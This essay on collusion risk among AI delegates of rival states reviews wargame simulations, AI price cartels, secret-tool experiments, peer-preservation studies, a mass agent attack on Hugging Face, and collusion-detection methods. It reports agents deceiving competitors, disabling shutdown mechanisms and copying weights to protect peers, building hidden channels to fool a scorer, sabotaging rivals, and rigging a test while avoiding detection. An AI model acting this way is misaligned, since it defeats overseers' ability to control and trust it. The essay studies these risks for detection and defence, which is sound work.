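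One dishonest delegate may be enough to defeat a proposal to pause AI development, which works differently from a gradual build-up. Suppose two governments must each decide whether to pause while researchers make the technology safer. Each assigns a value of 4 to a joint pause, 3 to racing while the other pauses, 2 to a race between them, and 0 to pausing alone. If a government thinks the other will pause with probability $q$, pausing is worth $4q$ and racing is worth $3q + 2(1-q)$, or $2 + q$. So it should pause only if $q$ is above two-thirds.

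If both governments think the other is 80% likely to pause, both will pause. But if government A's AI delegate persuades it that the chance is only 60%, A will race. Once B expects that, B will race too, even if its own delegate is honest. One dishonest delegate is therefore enough to prevent a pause, so delegates that want only that have little need to collude. Delegates that want the largest possible build-up, however, gain a great deal from each other's exaggerations.

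The delegate could also exaggerate the prize. If A came to value racing alone at 5, it would race whatever it expected B to do. Or the delegate could understate A's lead. A country that is nine months ahead can pause for six months and stay in front, but if its delegate reports a lead of five months, the same pause would appear to let the rival overtake it. In *AI 2027*, officials weigh their doubts about Agent-4 against the fact that DeepCent is only about two months behind. A false estimate of the gap would be hard to expose, since satellites can photograph a rival's data centres but can't show how good its algorithms are.

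A delegate doesn't have to lie for any of this to happen. If the rival is determined to race, racing might be the better choice, and an honest adviser would have to say so.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In Richardson's equations, overstating the rival's arms by 50% has the same effect as reporting them correctly and recommending a response that is 50% stronger. Two honest but overly combative advisers could therefore produce the same arms race as two dishonest ones. Researchers have tested whether language models are overly combative by having them play the leaders of rival states.

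Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. In each game, models led two fictional superpowers resembling those of the early Cold War. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced what they intended to do, and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's cities.

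At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. When one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

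In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. When it knew that the game would end on a certain turn, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time. Payne suspects that training models to be harmless makes them slower to escalate but doesn't rule escalation out. A ministry that tested such a system only in open-ended crises would have badly misjudged how it would act under a deadline.

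In games between copies of the same model, two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The scenarios were different, so the difference in outcomes may not be due to the models. But the Claude game is evidence against the idea that copies will cooperate merely because they are copies, at least when each is instructed to lead an opposing state.

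An earlier paper, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), looked at arms races more directly. It simulated eight nations over 14 one-day turns, with one model playing all eight nations in each simulation. The five models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten simulations from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

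Military capacity rose steadily for every model from every starting point, even though disarming would have given the simulated nations more political stability and influence abroad. Rivera and colleagues speculate that the models equated military spending with security. In Richardson's terms, that would be a high $k$. No model de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the 14 turns, though for most of them the rise in escalation wasn't statistically significant either. Nuclear strikes made up about 7% of actions with GPT-4-Base, which once gave the explanation "We have it! Let's use it," but they were rare with the other models.

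These models are now very old, and the experiment is mainly of historical interest. But it shows that matching build-ups appeared in the first generation of capable chatbots, which are unlikely to have colluded.

### Did the models or the games cause the escalation?

Payne's rules favoured aggression. Whichever side took the more escalatory action gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and territory decided the winner. Threats of strategic attack moved much less territory until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more valuable. The models didn't see the numbers behind the actions, but they could watch the territory change. The briefings also favoured aggression. According to one, backing down would set off a wave of defections among allies, and according to another, the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate.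 A player that never makes concessions under these rules may just be playing well.

All-out nuclear war happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower escalation step, and a random accident raised it to all-out war. Payne gave every nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of an accident that moved it up one to three steps. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that this left little room for error, since only nine steps separated the first nuclear action from the last. Payne reports the accidents openly and takes them as a sign of restraint in GPT-5.2. But the accident rule can't explain why tactical nuclear use was nearly universal.

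In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe AI players that behaved much more calmly. They put two nuclear-armed countries into a border crisis and let the players set their own aims. The players avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

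This suggests that the goals in a game cause the escalation, whereas others blame the models' training text, which contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson don't claim to have settled the matter. They ran each case only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which might also explain the result. They propose a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying the goals and the menu separately. The answer matters for delegates because governments will certainly give them goals, and a delegate that escalates when told to win a dispute would soon do so in a foreign ministry.

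Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious than language models and to de-escalate more. Payne cites an earlier comparison in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed. Computerised wargames were known for escalating more than human ones long before language models existed, perhaps because the programs didn't account for the non-material costs of war. Payne's tournament had no human players, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules.

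Human players are also an imperfect standard for judging AI players. League and Dawson point out that wargames encourage people to act more than they would in reality. And because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, there is no record of real decisions to check human or AI players against.

Running a biased model a thousand times will measure the bias precisely, but won't show that it is a bias. League and Dawson saw an example in their Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the game, apparently because the model was repeating history. If rival states' systems had learned from the same histories, they could share this error.

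Simple instructions can reduce escalation considerably. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral version of the eight-nation game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran each variation ten times. Without either change described here, the average escalation score was 6.37. Adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt, asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting, lowered the score to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of the model's output lowered it to 3.33. Some escalation remained in every variation.

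Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. That seems too strong, because their experiment used one small model and never measured whether the nations achieved their aims. A ministry can also add 50 words to a prompt in favour of standing firm rather than caution. Still, the result suggests that much of the escalation came from loose prompting and chance. A determined plan to keep tension high would probably not give way to such a small change in the prompt, unless the model was behaving well because it suspected a test.

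### What the simulations can say about collusion

In both Payne's tournament and the eight-nation game, the model played the state itself. It had no government to report to, and so nobody on its own side to deceive, which means neither game could have detected the kind of collusion that concerns states. Payne's models often misled each other, and Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, but a government may want its delegate to mislead a rival.

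The payoffs also left little room for collusion. In Payne's game, one side's territorial gain was the other's loss, and neither model gained anything from tension itself. A realistic test would have to give the delegates something both could gain at their governments' expense, such as more autonomy. In Rivera and colleagues' study, the eight nations could send each other private messages, which would have allowed explicit collusion, but the researchers were measuring escalation and didn't look for secret agreements against a principal.

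The long, quiet game between the two copies of GPT-5.2 is the closest thing in these results to a tacit understanding, in this case to keep the peace. But each copy may have been cautious regardless of what the other did, and only replacing one of them could distinguish between these explanations.

The simulations show that two AI systems can escalate against each other without any agreement, which affects how strongly a government should treat escalation as evidence of collusion. Suppose officials think there is a 1% chance that their delegate is colluding with the rival's, and that colluding delegates would always escalate. If honest delegates also escalated in 95% of crises, seeing both sides escalate would raise that probability only to about 1.05%. If honest delegates escalated in just 10% of crises, the probability would rise to about 9%. The dispute over where escalation comes from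 therefore matters for detecting collusion, because colluding models would be harder to distinguish from honest ones if honest ones often escalated too.

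## Experiments on collusion among current AI models

Unlike these wargames, other experiments have looked for collusion directly and found a lot of it, but they differ in whom the collusion harms. Price-fixing harms customers and benefits the sellers' owners, so an AI agent that joins a cartel may be serving its principal faithfully. A delegate that colluded with a rival state's delegate would be working against its own state, and only a few experiments test anything close to that.

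### Price-fixing

Before today's language models, Calvano and others (2020) studied pricing programs that used Q-learning, a way of learning by trial and error which action brings the most reward. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. Fish and others (2024) found that language models do this too, and that innocuous phrases in the prompt change how much they do it. According to *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), each of the older programs had adapted to the rival it trained with and stopped colluding when it faced a new one.

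Language models are more adaptable because they can talk. In simulated auctions with models from mid-2025, three buyers and three sellers were told only to maximise profit and were free to message each other. Models from every major developer used the messages to agree on minimum prices and take turns winning. Another model graded how serious this was, so any exact rate would be approximate, but the messages in which sellers told each other not to undercut are fairly clear evidence of collusion.

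The best-known case comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which AI agents run competing vending machines in the same place. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 played against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, and organised what Inc. describes as a "price cartel" with them. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Claude congratulated itself on its coordination. Claude also sent its competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Both the cartel and the bad referrals helped its own balance.

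A July 2026 round of a simulated vending competition included two American models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a Chinese one, Kimi K3. The models could email each other under pseudonyms (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026).

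At $2.15 each bottle earns 65 cents. Suppose the three sellers share the customers equally at that price, and that a seller who is one cent cheaper gets them all. Undercutting then raises Sol's profit from about 22 cents per customer to 64. If the others respond by cutting prices until nobody earns anything, the formula for the patience that an understanding requires gives a threshold discount factor of about 0.66, above which Sol does better to keep the agreement. Prices can change many times in a simulated year, so the discount factor from one change to the next should be close to 1, and a far-sighted Sol would have kept its word. Perhaps it wasn't looking that far ahead, or perhaps it expected the others to react slowly. Sol finished first anyway, with about $7,400 to Opus 5's $7,000 and Kimi K3's $3,200, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site relaying another outlet's report. A single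 round can't show whether the betrayal helped.

The tendency to form cartels also varies between versions of the same model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less than its predecessors. Claude Fable 5, tested after Opus 4.8, was the only model to start colluding on prices in a round against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

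Training seems to account for much of this. Anthropic blamed the earlier cartels on training for business tasks and on training to resist hostile agents. It left both out for Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the behaviour disappeared, though Andon Labs still found some cartels. On this evidence, a government that trained its delegate to resist a hostile counterpart might also make it more willing to strike illicit deals.

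In all of these games the agents could send messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game played both with and without them. Three to eight Claude agents sold the same product, which cost each of them 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but sellers with equal costs would also match prices if competition had driven them all down to 10. The post doesn't report how far above 10 the prices stayed, which is needed to tell collusion from competition.

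More competitors may make collusion harder, as Drexler would expect. Cahyono cites work by Keppo and colleagues in which adding sellers reduced collusion among language models, though not steadily.

### Accepting a secret advantage

The cartels arose from bargaining between the agents. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) instead offered models a ready-made way to collude and told them it was unfair. Four agents played either Liar's Bar, a card game in which players bluff and challenge each other's bluffs, or Cleanup, in which players compete to collect apples that stop growing unless somebody cleans the river.

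One agent was offered a secret tool and could refuse it without penalty. The tool was either a private channel to one other player or a set of strategic hints for the two of them. In Liar's Bar, for example, the hints were to let each other's bluffs pass and challenge everyone else's. If the agent accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, the private channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging that the tools were unfair. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. But when Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, without the word "unfair" or the hostile language, Claude accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Four newer models,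 including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the tools under the neutral wording.

It's unclear whether the refusals were about fairness. Zeng and Rudzicz also offered tools that were open to all players on equal terms. Qwen accepted these every time, so it seemed to distinguish fair offers from unfair ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused them too, so it may just have been rejecting unusual offers.

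An agent willing to collude could succeed only if it chose a partner that was also willing. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time, but it chose Claude as its partner in 97% of cases, and Claude always refused, so only 3% of its offers led to an alliance. DeepSeek-R1 made the same mistake and succeeded 5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always chose GPT-4.1 and succeeded 97% of the time. These agents faced no penalty for choosing badly, whereas a delegate that approached an honest counterpart might be shut down.

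When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints 14% of the time, down from 100%, though it still took the private channel every time. The eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, behaved exactly as before.

Two features of the experiment limit what we can infer from the acceptance rates. The offer came from the game, which a model could reasonably take as permission. And the victims were opponents the model was supposed to beat, so accepting did not betray anyone it worked for. By contrast, a delegate that accepted a secret channel to its counterpart would have to hide it from its own government.

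The effect of wording is more troubling for governments. A delegate seeking a secret understanding would probably avoid calling it that, and might instead suggest a technical exchange to reduce misunderstandings. A model that refuses anything labelled as a conspiracy could still agree to that. The delegate might not need to make a formal proposal either. In *Who Else Is In?* (2026), agents found partners for collusion through clues in ordinary public discussion, and monitors that could read the whole conversation missed many of these exchanges.

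### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Cahyono asked what keeps collusion going once it has started. In his experiment, two agents repeatedly checked pieces of code and then accepted or rejected each other's work. Their instructions allowed them to accept only if they had seen the other agent's complete log. But the logs were 2,000 to 24,000 characters long, and the agents could send only 200 characters at a time in two rounds, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. Each correct verdict earned 10 points, and because the work was usually sound, accepting it usually earned the points. Cahyono calls an episode collusive if both agents accepted anyway.

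He saved the history of each pair after its second collusive episode and restarted the pair from that point under different conditions, so he could compare each pair with itself. He used 15 histories for each of three recent models. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents broke the rule.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
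| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Fine of 10 points, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Fine of 10 points, with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward was necessary to start the behaviour, since pairs that never received it hardly ever broke the rule. Afterwards the agents' memory was enough to sustain it, and usually even part of that memory was enough. When Cahyono removed only the past chat, only the private reflections or only the reasons given for each reward, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and missing part.

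Several results are null. The unexplained fine had no significant effect on any model. GPT-6-Luna's fall to 56% after it was told the reward had stopped wasn't consistent across histories, and only 8 of its 15 pairs colluded less. However, the fine was a weak test. If it was deducted from the reward, it cancelled the 10 points for a correct acceptance, so the agent was no worse off than if it had rejected. A fine of 50 might have worked better.

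Cahyono also tried two market games but could use neither. New agents showed no competitive behaviour in them, so he couldn't tell persistent collusion from what the agents would have done anyway. This is a problem for price-fixing experiments in general, because if a new model charges high prices from the start, high prices later are weak evidence of an agreement.

The results most relevant to rival states come from replacing one of the two agents with a new one. When the reward had stopped, the new agent never accepted unverified work, but its partner still did in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. When the reward continued, the new agent soon learned to accept unverified work too. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When both agents were new, it emerged that quickly in 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs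 and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. DeepSeek's pairs always colluded within five episodes in both conditions. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs that paired different models. Most of these 90 runs paired a Chinese model with an American one.

Replacing an agent's partner with an honest one also tests whether the agents are colluding or just have parallel interests. By that test, most of what Cahyono measured isn't collusion, because the remaining agent carried on without a willing partner. Some of the behaviour did depend on the partner, since Gemini's rate fell from 100% with its old partner to 56% with the honest one, and GPT-6-Luna's fell from 88% to 73%. The rewards are also evidence against collusion. Each agent earned points for its own correct verdicts whatever the other decided, so neither had anything to enforce. Cahyono concludes that a colluding agent has learned to treat a summary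 as enough evidence, and that this belief doesn't depend on the partner.

The agents also weren't covering for bad work. When Cahyono lifted the character limit and planted faults in the code, agents that had been colluding read the full logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. They had been ignoring a rule that made their job impossible, not plotting together.

Still, a government could suffer from habits of this kind. A delegate that has learned over several years that it can exaggerate without being contradicted might keep doing so after the original reason has gone. If the ministry installed a new model, it would probably give it the old one's records, since they contain everything the ministry knows about the rival, and the new model might pick up the habit from them.

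### Protecting another model

A delegate might shield its counterpart even if it gained nothing. Potter and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks whose outcome determined whether another AI agent would survive. In some, the model graded the agent's work, and a low grade meant shutdown. In others, the model had to clear or move files on a server that held the agent's weights. Some models inflated the grade, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights to safety, and did so more often for agents they had worked well with.

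*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication from the same year, confirmed the direction of the effect, but not its exact size, in three American models and two Chinese ones. It also found that models protected a human colleague who might lose his job about as much as they protected an AI agent. This counts against the idea that models are loyal to each other because they are machines. Even so, a model that covers for an agent it was told to evaluate is disobeying its instructions.

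AI delegates of hostile states would probably not have a warm working relationship. Models showed some favour to agents with poor records, but less than to agents with good ones. The replication varied the other agent's record and whether it was human, but not which country had built it. No published study seems to have tested whether an American model would protect a Chinese one, or the reverse.

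### The Hugging Face attack

The largest known case of collusion among AI agents happened by accident, during a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 with thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a general way to fool the program that scored them. There was so much material that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

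This was secret cooperation at the expense of the agents' own principal, and nobody had given them a channel. They made one out of a shared software repository. An analogous gap between two states' systems isn't absurd, since both sides' programmers download some of the same public code. (Anderson mentions that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.)

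But all the agents in the July attack came from one developer and had the same goal, a passing score. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under another agent's direction played an important part, because it taught them to defer to other agents. Nobody knows whether they would also defer to an agent working for a foreign government. A delegate that followed its counterpart's orders for nothing in return would be easier to subvert than the delegates in the game-theoretic models, which require a share of the proceeds.

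### Agents with incompatible instructions

In the experiment closest to the case of rival delegates, Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting tasks. They had to rewrite the same program, which ran on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each of several Claude models, and each run lasted four hours.

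With every model tested, the agents ended up fighting each other. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that found and killed competing processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. The agents were copies of one model, but that didn't prevent the conflict, just as it hadn't stopped two copies of Claude from fighting a nuclear war in Payne's tournament.

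The outcome of these conflicts depended heavily on the model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended when one agent locked the others out, or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of those one agent had first won by force and then given up its advantage. In a typical truce, the agents realised that they had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a human to decide.

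The truce wasn't collusion, because the delegates made it openly and returned the decision to the people in charge. A government would be glad to have delegates that did this in a crisis.

In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents settled the matter themselves by agreeing to test which language performed best and let the winner keep the program. The Rust agent looked for tests that seemed neutral but would favour Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught doing so. After it won, the Go and TypeScript agents accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for.

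The tournaments come close to what states have to fear. Agents with opposed instructions negotiated a binding procedure, and two of them abandoned their principals' aims because of it. The equivalent in a border dispute would be two delegates agreeing on a formula for drawing the line, and the loser then advising its government to withdraw. But the agents acted with limited secrecy and gained nothing for themselves. The users may not have lost either, since the alternative was a program that nobody could use. The tournaments are therefore at most a borderline case of collusion as defined here.

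Making a truce and colluding take many of the same abilities. In both cases, an agent must see what its opponent wants, propose terms both can accept, and trust the opponent to keep them. The difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 suggests that newer models may be getting better at this, although Anthropic cautions that greater capability doesn't reliably bring this improvement. Mythos-class models were also better at locking their rivals out.

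### What carries over to rival states

Most of the experiments gave the agents a way to communicate and an incentive to collude. Rival states try to stop their delegates from communicating with each other and would not knowingly give them such an incentive.

| | Who loses if the agents cooperate? | Can they communicate? | What do they gain together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machines | Customers | Yes, by email | Higher profits |
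| Secret tools | The other players | Yes, if both accept the channel | Points |
| Code checking | Their operator | Yes, briefly | Points, earned separately |
| Hugging Face attack | Their developer and an outside company | Not officially | A passing score |
| Turf war | Perhaps some of their users | Yes, on a shared machine | An end to the sabotage |
| Rival states' delegates | Both states | Not officially | Autonomy and resources, if they want them |

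The lack of a communication channel between delegates is probably the less reliable protection against collusion. The Hugging Face agents built their own channel, and Anthropic's sellers coordinated using only a public price list. But a public price is a much clearer signal than delegates would have, since they would have to infer each other's intentions from speeches, budgets and troop movements.

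It is harder to tell whether delegates would gain anything by colluding. Sellers in a simulation gain from higher prices because they are instructed to make money. No experiment has given agents more autonomy or computing power in return for keeping two principals afraid of each other, so none has tested whether models would pursue those rewards. The Hugging Face agents were only trying to get a passing score, so delegates might collude without seeking power if their ministries rated them by their warnings.

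The price-fixing results apply least to the AI systems of rival states, since the agents in the cartels were doing what their owners had asked. They show that models will break rules and deceive others in pursuit of a goal, but not that they will abandon the goal. They might even be mildly reassuring, because a delegate as single-minded as GPT-5.6 Sol would probably betray its counterpart as soon as its own state could profit. That would harm diplomacy, but it would also make collusion harder to sustain. The experiments in which agents went against their instructions are more relevant, but they all involved agents that worked for the same operator or shared a machine.

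Rival states might use related models, through theft or shared training data, and the experiments give some idea of how such models would behave. Anthropic found that copies of a model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the agents could talk, they all adopted the same strategy and all defected at once, which left them all worse off. Functional decision theory recommends that they cooperate. Similar models may therefore make the same harmful choice more often than they collude.

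American and Chinese models have colluded in these experiments as readily as others. But in the July vending round the agents used human pseudonyms, and in Cahyono's experiment the new agent took over the old one's name without announcement. The agents in both didn't know whose model they were dealing with, or that the other side was supposed to be an enemy. A state's AI delegate would know both, and its government would keep reminding it.

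## Testing for collusion across borders

The researchers who ran these experiments could read both agents' messages, but Washington and Beijing keep their AI delegates' reports secret from each other, so neither can easily find out whether the two delegates are raising the same alarm. Even if one government learned that they were, the match could come from collusion, parallel interest, shared error or a real threat. A laboratory can get around this by simulating both states.

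### An experiment with known answers

Suppose language models advise the governments of two simulated states, A and B. The experimenter decides how many missiles each state really has and gives each adviser imperfect intelligence about the other side. On every turn, each adviser reports an estimate of the other side's missiles to its government, which then decides how many missiles to build and how much the adviser may do without approval. The governments should be simple programs with fixed rules, so that any change in the results comes from the advisers.

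The experimenter then varies whether the advisers gain autonomy when tension rises, whether they can message each other, and whether they come from the same developer. The main measurement in every run is the adviser's error, which is the number of missiles it reports minus the true number. Honest advisers also make errors when their intelligence data is poor, so a simple statistical program should estimate the number from the same data as a baseline.

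In further runs, a program that always reports honestly replaces B's adviser, so only A's adviser might be biased. B builds the same missiles as before. In a simulation, this replacement takes only a few lines of code.

If B really has 100 missiles, or 140 in the case of a real threat, the four explanations predict different average overstatements by A's adviser:

| | Autonomy fixed | Autonomy rises with tension | Autonomy rises with tension, B's adviser honest |
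|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Parallel interest | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Shared error | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Real threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Actual results would probably show a mixture of causes. Overstatements of 10, 40 and 25 would suggest that 10 came from error, 15 from the adviser's own interest and 15 from its dependence on the other adviser. Detecting small differences takes many runs. If the overstatement typically varied by 40 missiles from run to run, 50 runs per column would barely distinguish a gap of 15 from chance, but 200 would do so easily.

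The other two variations help explain the overstatement. If it appears only when the advisers can talk to each other, the collusion is explicit. If advisers from one developer make matching errors even with fixed autonomy and no contact, the likely cause is their shared training. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports 3,604 simulated games about a dispute over Greenland, and warns that an advisory system built only on one developer's models would reflect a single geopolitical outlook.

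Some understandings are about keeping quiet, and an honest program in B wouldn't necessarily disturb them. Each adviser should therefore sometimes receive proof that the other has exaggerated, and a reward for passing it on. If A's adviser keeps the proof to itself, the experimenter can have B's adviser expose A's once. If A's adviser then starts using its own proof, it had probably been keeping quiet because the other did. (It might also have learned from the example, so some advisers should see an exposure in an unrelated dispute instead.)

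A harder choice is whether to tell the advisers to want autonomy. If the instructions include this goal, the experiment measures how well a model pursues a goal it was given, as the vending-machine games did. If they don't, it measures whether the model seeks autonomy at all, and it may well not. Both versions are worth running. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tried something in between by inviting agents to join a secret scheme and telling them the decision was theirs. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused, though all were copies of the same small model.

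Nobody seems to have published an experiment like this one. The models in Payne's tournament had no government to mislead.

The closest work on measuring the harm is *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which audits teams of agents that are supposed to cooperate on tasks such as scheduling meetings and transferring hospital patients. It calculates regret, the gap between the best available result and the actual one, and compares the regret of a pair suspected of colluding with that of the other agents. A second model reads the messages and rates them for collusion. In the proposed experiment, regret would be what each government lost by not having honest advice.

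When Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without suggesting any misuse, the pair gained on its teammates with 11 of the 19 models tested, and the rating of the messages rose markedly with only 2. Random variation alone would favour the pair about half the time, so the figure of 11 is weaker evidence than it looks. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, both figures rose to 15.

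The audit requires knowing in advance which agents to suspect and what result they should have produced. An experimenter knows both, but a government doesn't know what its arms policy would have been with perfect advice.

### Looking inside the delegate

A government that suspects its own delegate could examine the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in them. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) introduced NARCBench, a set of tests for such probes, in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. They trained probes on simulated committees in which some members secretly worked together, and combined every member's scores into one score for the group.

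The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen colluding group scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On an unfamiliar task, a card game with secret signalling, the best method for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00. But the probes carried over only partly to other researchers' simulations, in which agents colluded without instructions, the kind of collusion states would have most reason to fear. Reading transcripts wouldn't have solved this problem, since in one of those simulations the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

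Mohsin and Rahman found a flaw in how researchers had tested these probes. Every colluder had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. They added agents that received the same instruction and refused. A probe trained by the NARCBench recipe couldn't tell the colluders from the refusers, with an AUROC of 0.46. A probe trained with refusers among its examples caught 86% of attempts before the committee voted, with false alarms in 1% of honest cases. But it too relied mostly on the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction from the text the model was processing, the AUROC for colluders against refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

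This flaw would matter a great deal in a foreign ministry, where even an honest delegate has secret instructions, which may include misleading the other side. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose internal state differs from normal. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of agents that refused to collude and 76% of agents that had used a private channel honestly.

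A disloyal delegate's motive would probably come from its training, so there would be no written instruction to find. Mohsin and Rahman imitated this by training a collusive goal into some agents' weights. The better probe ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. But at its existing threshold, it also flagged between 21% and 28% of the honest discussions. A different probe, trained only on agents that had freely chosen whether to collude, flagged none of the honest discussions but caught only 14% of the collusive ones. On episodes from another study, in which collusion had arisen on its own, the better probe did no better than chance.

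Both teams read the activations of every agent, which no state could do with its rival's delegate. But each agent gets its own score before the scores are combined, so a government could score just its own delegate. To do this, it would need the model's weights or help from the company that holds them. No one knows how well a probe works when only one of the two suspected agents can be observed.

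### Testing how the delegate reacts to messages

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes a test that needs no access to activations. If a message contains a private code, its intended recipient should react to the exact wording, whereas an outsider should react only to the meaning. Denamganaï ran simulated markets and recorded everything one seller's model received. The test replays this record to the model with the other seller's message reworded but its meaning unchanged. It does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the model that lacks the seller's private instructions and notes.

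The score is the change in the partner's behaviour minus the change in the outsider's. For example, if the partner holds its price in 90% of replays before rewording and 30% after, and the outsider behaves the same in both, the score is 0.6. Denamganaï measured a score of 0.59 when the sellers had a code, but the score was close to zero without one, even when the sellers shared their profits.

Reading the messages worked much worse. A monitoring model that saw only one seller's messages found no collusion in any of 50 markets. When it saw every seller's messages, it reported collusion in 9 of the 10 markets where nobody had instructions to collude. Denamganaï treats these reports as mistakes, but the sellers in those markets openly discussed minimum prices, so the monitor may have been right.

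A government could use the replay test with its own delegate as the recipient. It would need the delegate's records, a copy of the model and the texts the delegate received from the other side, such as draft treaties. Because the test needs nothing from inside the rival's system, it is the most promising published method for rival states, though nobody has tried it in that setting. Denamganaï used one model and ten markets per condition, wrote the sender's messages in advance, and assumed that the colluders didn't know about the test.

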